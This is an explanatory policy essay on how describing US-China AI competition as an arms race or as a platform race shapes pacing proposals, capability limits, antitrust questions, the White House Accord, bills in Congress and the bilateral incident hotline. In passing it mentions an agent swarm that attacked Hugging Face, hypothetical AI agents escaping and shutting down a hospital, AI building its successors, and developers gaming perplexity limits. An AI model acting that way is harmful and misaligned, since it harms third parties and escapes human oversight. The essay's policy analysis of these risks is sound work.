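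Grace Werner described how this could happen in an August 2024 article for the magazine Palladium. Her argument has four steps:

1. Americans say that whoever leads in AI will dominate for good. Vice President Vance, for example, has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."
2. Chinese leaders hear this. If they believe it, they have to conclude that falling behind America would mean permanent subjugation for China.
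3. They speed up their own work on AI.
4. Americans take this as proof that they were right, and speed up too.

Werner adds that Chinese leaders who lost hope of catching up might try to stop American AI instead, perhaps by seizing Taiwan and its chip factories.

Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition". They think it would create a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like a threat to another.

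Whether calling AI competition an arms race can help start one depends on the game the countries are in. A speech about the rival's intentions can change a country's best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the rival does. In the KU Leuven example of two equal countries, racing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 80% likely to race. A speech that raised China's estimate of that likelihood from 70% to 85% would change its best choice, but one that raised it from 20% to 35% would not.

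Talk can also change what a country expects to lose by coming second. Suppose China's leaders think that losing control of AI would be 1.2 times as bad as winning is good, and that second place is worth 0.3 times as much as first. In the same model, their best choice is to hold back if they expect America to do the same. If American speeches convince them that second place is worth nothing, their best choice is to race, even if they are sure America will hold back.

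### Has China reacted to the words?

Werner found that AI companies at first presented AI as a benefit to all humanity, but that over the two years to 2024 they and their investors increasingly described a contest between nations that only one side could win. She thinks some of them wanted to avoid regulation or to profit from geopolitical conflict, but that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sincerely believed AI was winner-take-all.

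Her evidence about China's reaction mostly concerns American actions rather than words. She cites China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024. But by her own account the limits were retaliation for American trade restrictions, and the fund was China's third in a decade, so the programme began well before the companies changed their tone. Even if Americans had never talked about a race, China would have known that it could no longer buy the best chips.

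It is also hard to say who started the talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But Senator Ted Cruz had already warned about ceding leadership in AI to China in the autumn of 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Russia's Vladimir Putin added to the talk in 2017 when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes his remark, then argues that talk of an arms race creates risks of its own.

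Some early American talk of an arms race was exaggerated. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The most direct evidence that the words matter is an anecdote in Transformer's article. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim, that America is in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's impression, but it describes the second step of Werner's argument happening in China.

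Chinese policy shows less sign of a race. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't clearly racing towards superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

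If about a decade of race talk has not yet produced a Chinese race to AGI, the effect of words is probably weaker or slower than Werner feared. However, China could have secret plans that differ from its published ones, and some evidence suggests that it has begun to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America for security reasons. A government would do such things if it had begun to race, but also if it were protecting a valuable industry.

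### Is there anything to win?

The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious end, the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no such end. To win a military AI race for good, they say, America would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Politicians who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these.

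Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but these depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than an idea.

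These are better arguments against the word "race" than against "arms race". The nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and its secrets leaked, yet it was expensive and dangerous. Leaks do weaken Werner's first step, because a country that can soon copy the leader has less to fear from coming second. Recursive self-improvement could be an exception. Arbel and Tokson doubt that its returns would be exponential, but they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described.

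*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, makes a different objection. It argues that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and that people mistakenly project this onto nations. Many countries can gain from AI at once, because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity. The paper argues that the arms-race metaphor does particular harm to countries other than America and China, because it makes AI policy look like a matter of choosing a side. These countries would do better to find out where they depend on foreign chips, data and models.

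Another Bennett School article, *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), gives evidence of agreement that the metaphor obscures. It describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected these bodies to divide along geopolitical lines but found that they had similar priorities, such as data protection and accountability for algorithms. This is encouraging, but a government gives up much less by agreeing on data protection than by slowing its most capable AI.

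### The case for speaking plainly about danger

AI has military uses whatever people call the contest. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). A government that saw AI only as a market for chatbots and office software would be slow to protect its power stations and banks from such models.

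Rivals may also race without speeches encouraging them to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that powerful players are inevitably tempted to treat AI as a race, because it promises so much money, power and control. In the games, races could develop between companies alone, especially when governments left them free to ignore the risks. In some games, careless competition between two American companies led China to respond with a physical attack. Governments would therefore not remove the danger by ending their talk of an arms race. But the players had probably heard about an AI race before playing, so the games can't show what people would do without such talk.

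In a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and visible move to AGI would be safer than a slow one "in a fog of uncertainty", because countries could plan for it openly (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is. America and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

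Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, for example through published tests and records of computing use, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even if no one deliberately hurries. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger. He notes that developers once held some models back for many months, but now typically describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks.

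James Fearon's essay undermines the claim that losing the race means subjugation, at least for countries with nuclear weapons. He argues that even AGI could not give an attacker a reliable way to destroy all of a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons at once. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks, while the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly feared such an attack might still strike first. That risk is a good reason to avoid exaggerating what AI will do for its owner.

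Playing down the technology has risks too. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction to be less likely to start a war over it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. They take the fear of being overtaken seriously, and count it as one of three dangers of a race, along with war and loss of control. (Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent.)

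The security case therefore supports naming specific threats. A government can warn that AI helps hackers, and fund better defences, without telling its rival that whoever comes second will lose everything.

### What Trump and Bessent said

In September 2026, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line Rendall and colleagues quote. A Chinese official could conclude from it that second place is worth little and that America doesn't intend to slow down. Either belief makes racing more attractive.

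Bessent had combined race talk with diplomacy earlier that year. In April he put America's lead at only three to six months, but dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up rapidly. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In May, during a summit in Beijing, he said the two countries were discussing guardrails to keep the most powerful models from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

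Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. Werner had predicted the opposite, that a country afraid of falling permanently behind would become harder to cooperate with. The talks are some evidence for Bessent's view, since they took place after years of race rhetoric. But both governments want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, so this was probably the easiest subject to agree on.

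China's government describes AI differently. Its main economic planning body compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper People's Daily, according to Transformer. The comparison fits China's emphasis on using AI throughout its economy. It also suits China because the country has fewer advanced chips, and so has more to gain from competing over practical uses than over the largest training runs.

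Race talk has delayed, but not prevented, at least one mild American safety measure. Trump postponed signing an order on AI, saying it could make America less competitive with China, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order that asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release.

### Does the language change what the public wants?

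The closest thing to a direct test comes from a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*. In an experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles:

- The first said America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
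- The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two proposals, one to invest more in military AI and the other to cooperate with China even if that somewhat reduced America's advantages.

The article about staying ahead and the one quoting Hawking had little effect. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This suggests that talk of an arms race can make people more cautious when it comes as a warning. But the experiment can't show what the phrase "arms race" does by itself, because all the participants had read the phrase. It also didn't test American or Chinese leaders, whose reactions matter most to Werner's argument.

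Later polls asked about priorities but didn't test the effect of arms-race language. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as support for the White House's competitive approach, but the question didn't mention any downside of leading. Answers change when a poll does mention one. In Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result.

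The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found between 59% and 78% support for federal oversight across eight differently worded questions. The institute campaigns for caution. The questions also described different policies, so the range doesn't measure the effect of race language either. Still, these polls give politicians little reason to think voters want them to give up safety rules to beat China.

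Many Americans also think their country is behind. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said America was, although the best American models are months ahead on tests. So when a politician warns about losing to China, many voters already believe it is happening.

### Who gains from each description?

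Companies and politicians use the contest with China to argue for very different things. The examples in this table come from Transformer and Roll Call:

| Who | How they describe the contest | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | A military contest | More military spending on AI, including on their products |
| Anthropic | A contest for military and economic power | Tighter limits on chip sales to China |
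| Nvidia | A contest to spread American technology | Freedom to sell chips abroad |
| OpenAI | Democratic AI against authoritarian AI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A contest that regulation would hand to China | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| Andy Barr, a Republican congressman | A race that America is about to lose | More coal power for data centres |
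| Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman | A race in which America is giving up its advantages | Tighter limits on chip sales to China |

The arms-race description has been profitable for defence companies. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That same year he co-wrote a paper, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warning that fear of losing could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

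The platform description suits companies that want to export. If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to deny China chips, and every sale abroad counts as a success. David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". That definition is close to Sriram Krishnan's market-share measure, and it suits Nvidia very well. Anthropic also benefits from the position it takes, since the chip controls it supports hold back its Chinese competitors.

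The arms-race and platform-race descriptions lead to opposite policies on exports, but companies can use either to oppose regulation at home, because rules might slow down a weapons programme or drive away an exporter's customers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the national-security rhetoric used against domestic rules also reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

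Critics of the race narrative also have interests. China benefits if Americans believe it isn't racing, and campaigners for regulation benefit if fear of China has less influence. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China.

A description can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. Whether the speaker accepts its inconvenient consequences is a better test of sincerity than whether they benefit from it. A developer that believes it is in an arms race should welcome strict rules to protect its models from foreign spies, even if the rules slow its research. A developer that describes AI as an ordinary market should accept ordinary product liability.

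## What kinds of agreement does each description make possible?

A developer that accepts costly safety rules will want its rivals to follow them too. When the rivals are companies in one country, their government can enforce the rules with inspections and fines, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The danger is a cartel, in which the leading companies use safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition.

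In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes the American developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma in which none will slow down unless it knows the others won't take advantage. A national rule would give them that assurance. It would do less to calm investors. AI stocks fell after the leaders of four companies called for restraint in September 2026.

Countries in an arms race have no government above them, so each has to verify for itself that the other is keeping its promises. Each side fears that the other will sign an agreement and then secretly speed up.

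The faster AI is improving, the better verification has to be. Suppose one country breaks an agreement for three months before the other finds out. If research is going at its usual speed, the violator gains three months. If AI has made research ten times faster, the violator gains the equivalent of two and a half years. At 100 times the usual speed, the gain is 25 years, about as large a lead as the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if countries make it before self-improvement has sped up much, or if the agreement limits self-improvement.

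### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay includes agreements of both kinds. He calls his proposal pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Developers would go on training models, but more slowly. The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
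2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

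This was a change of mind for Amodei. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that in January he thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September, he worried that AI had begun to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

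Both reasons concern the danger of AI, and neither gives him grounds to expect more restraint from China. His position is still consistent, because a greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But to answer his own objection from January, he still needs a reason to trust China. His answer, quoted in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, is that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be "limited enough that defection would not be militarily existential".

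Ironclad verification looks a long way off, because even the first step, giving evaluators access, is incomplete. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, in order to protect trade secrets. If companies that volunteered for inspection limit what a friendly evaluator in their own country can see, Alibaba is unlikely to show more to an American one.

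In his November sequel, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier more generally. The speed limits are the main addition. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a small, voluntary speed limit.

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed in most areas, and to keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This partly answers Karpf's (2026) criticism, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the industry should not police itself and that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning.

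### Can America slow down and widen its lead?

Amodei also wants to keep China behind. He supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. To that end, he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in November. In a paper about where the contest might stand in 2028, his company, Anthropic, likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that their task is largely to avoid wasting their existing advantage in computing power.

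As long as China is outside the agreement, chip controls complement slowing down, because pacing uses up America's lead and the controls help to preserve it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put America's lead at about four to eight months. On those estimates, if America reached those levels a year late and China kept to its own schedule, China would get there about four to eight months before America.

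President Trump gave a higher figure in September, when he said America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, America could delay for roughly as long as Amodei wants without falling behind. Trump drew the opposite conclusion and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

China's schedule also depends partly on America's. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers that distil their models would wait longer for each new one, and tighter chip controls would slow them further. Amodei's claim that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead is therefore plausible for a delay of a few months. For a delay of one or two years, it holds only if the controls work very well or China slows down too.

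The two aims conflict when America asks for China's agreement. In the KU Leuven model, a country that falls further behind has less to gain from restraint. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei also wants America not to relax its export controls during the talks, which rules out the most obvious concession it could offer in return for inspections.

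However, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that a longer American lead would give America more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If that belief keeps China racing, a wider gap might make it more willing to negotiate. But leverage is useful only if America is prepared to offer something in return. If America intends to keep the controls whatever China does, China gains little by signing an agreement.

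Chip controls also affect verification. A country with fewer advanced chips can't develop AI as fast in secret, and inspectors have fewer chips to check. But controls encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest for inspectors to find.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement based on how capable a model is instead of how quickly it improves. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles they want the industry to adopt. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though these could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it would mainly have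 to show that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants exactly what its makers intended. They argue that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, however well they built it.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes competition between companies as a platform race in which "many companies can succeed". It also gives a commercial reason for common standards. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. If every company had to meet the same standard, pausing would cost a company much less.

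They suggest setting the thresholds with perplexity alongside other tests. Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it.

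GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench. One attraction of perplexity is that no model can get a perfect score on it, because people's choice of words is never completely predictable. But on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

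Kaplan's last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model a better hacker or researcher without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore use its computers to keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Altman and Brockman's other tests would have to detect the abilities the model gained. The measure could also be easy to game. For example, a developer might train its model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while leaving its coding ability intact.

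A regulator that could inspect American companies could replace a bad measure when it found one, but two hostile governments would have to renegotiate, and the one that was gaming the measure would have a reason to refuse. Even a well-designed limit on capability also doesn't help anyone detect a model that a government is hiding.

### Would a slowdown lock in the leaders?

After Amodei published his September essay, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support for some kind of slowdown. Smaller companies were more suspicious. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that if the industry froze, whoever had the strongest model at the time would dominate the market. He estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind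 the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also thought that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

Whether they are right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both normally improve at the same speed:

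| Limit | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 |
| Everyone stops for a year | 18 months | 6 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 12 months | 6 |
| Only the leader goes at half speed | 6 months | 0 |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | 6 months | 0 |

A freeze keeps the gap between the leader and its rivals open, so the leader profits from it for longer. If the leader's model earns a premium of $2 billion a month until a rival matches it, as in the earlier invented example, a year's freeze is worth an extra $24 billion to the leader. A speed limit on everyone has a similar but milder effect. A ceiling on capability narrows the gap, because the leader has to wait at the ceiling while others catch up.

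A developer could not cross Altman and Brockman's thresholds until it proved that its safeguards were adequate. The thresholds would therefore help companies like Cohere, unless only the largest developers could afford to produce that proof.

However, the follower in the table could also be Chinese. If China stays outside the agreement, a ceiling that lets Cohere catch up with OpenAI lets Moonshot catch up too. The rules that do most to ease the fear of a cartel are therefore the ones that most alarm people who believe in an arms race. A freeze that applied to everyone, including China, would ease their alarm but strengthen the fear of a cartel.

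### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers say the products they pay for will improve more slowly as a result.

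American law lets competitors hold the same opinion, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic also cut their prices later that month, which cartels don't usually do. But a private agreement to limit training would be harder to defend, since the companies would be agreeing on how good their products could be.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who addressed a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

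Antitrust guidance has an advantage over an exemption because it could confirm, for example, that companies may warn each other about a security flaw, while leaving courts free to punish them for fixing prices in the name of safety. A law that limited the pace of development would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors.

### What could an inspector count?

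None of this would bind China. Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about the idea of a slowdown. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has instead proposed a negotiated freeze, in which America and China would stop training and releasing new models until both could be sure the leading AI systems would not escape human control.

Rice's freeze would require greater sacrifices than Amodei's pacing, but it would be easier to verify. Any large training run would violate a freeze, whereas pacing allows some runs, so an inspector has to judge whether the models are improving too fast.

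Checking a limit on AI self-improvement is harder than counting missiles, which was how America and the Soviet Union checked their arms treaties. A missile silo is a large object with one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it. A satellite can also find a data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. A developer that normally uses a tenth of its computers for research could multiply its research effort by ten by switching the rest over. Its customers would notice the loss of service, but a secret government data centre has no customers. Better algorithms can also speed up self-improvement without any new chips.

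Chips are easier to count than the automated researchers that run on them, and a country's supply of chips limits how many of these researchers it can run. But an agreement based on chips would have to set a limit for each country. Equal limits would require America to give up its large advantage in computing power, while limits proportional to each country's current supply would make China's disadvantage permanent.

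Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology that countries could use even if they don't trust each other. It would have to let an inspector confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing the model or the customers' data. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they think their preferred form of pacing will be impossible later without preparation now. Under that form, governments would first define when automated research becomes severely dangerous. A company that crossed that line would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

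### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes from the text:

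- monitoring of its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and controls to keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

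These promises suit a platform race, in which a company wants customers to trust its product. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They do not agree to limit their speed, or to wait if a rival's safety work falls behind.

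The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose lenient ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards and accepted that turning the controls into law over time might make sense.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, and none of them was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

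| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and power for the government to limit how fast capabilities grow |

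The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. Its liability rule would also cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei feared a takeover of the internet within six to 12 months. Even if Congress passed the act immediately, those measures would start too late to prevent that.

A rule about releases, like the one in the MONITOR Act, works better in a platform race than in an arms race. It can keep a dangerous product away from customers, but a developer that uses its best model only for its own research never has to ask for approval.

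### The hotline and the November talks

The agreements between America and China are much narrower. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's government confirmed both, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but used the term "AI" rather than "SI".

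The channel is useful because one side could mistake an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, China's leaders would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a similar example of what the two sides might report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used if an agent broke into websites in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to use the channel.

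By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. On his return, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super", but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a person should always be involved before AI launches a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition for AI supremacy. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted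 China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

The hotline meets Amodei's condition that an agreement be limited. If China failed to report an incident, America would miss a warning, but it wouldn't lose the arms race as a result. The promise about military decisions is harder to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program approved an attack. But each country has its own reason to keep the promise, since a general who hands a major operation to software risks starting a war by mistake.

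McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The November promises go slightly further, but they still don't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

### Measures that make sense under both descriptions

Fist and colleagues looked for policies that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous. They wanted policies that were cheap, that did not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and that did not create a regulator which a few companies could use to concentrate power. A similar test works for the two descriptions of the race:

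| Measure | Use in a platform race | Use in an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Careless companies can't undercut careful ones by hiding what they do | A government can prove what its own developers are doing, if it decides to |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Customers and regulators learn about faults | The hotline has something to carry |
| Protection against theft of models | A developer keeps the income from its research | A rival state can't close the gap by spying |
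| Verification technology | Regulators can check a company without exposing its trade secrets | Countries can check each other |
| Liability for harm to outsiders | Developers have to count the damage they do to others | Fewer accidents that another country might mistake for attacks |

Other measures, such as limits on chip sales to China, are much easier to defend if the competition is described as an arms race than as a platform race. An antitrust exemption for the leading companies would be easier to justify if their rivalry could end in catastrophe than if they were only competing for subscribers.

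A speed limit on self-improvement is the hardest agreement to match to one description. It would put American companies at fairly little disadvantage to one another, since every developer would have to obey it, although the leaders would keep their advantage for longer. Someone who believes in an arms race could accept it if China had the same limit or if America's lead would outlast it. With a lead of four to eight months, America could delay by three months and still be ahead, even if China didn't slow down. A delay of a year would need either China's agreement, with some way to verify it, or a much larger lead than most estimates suggest.
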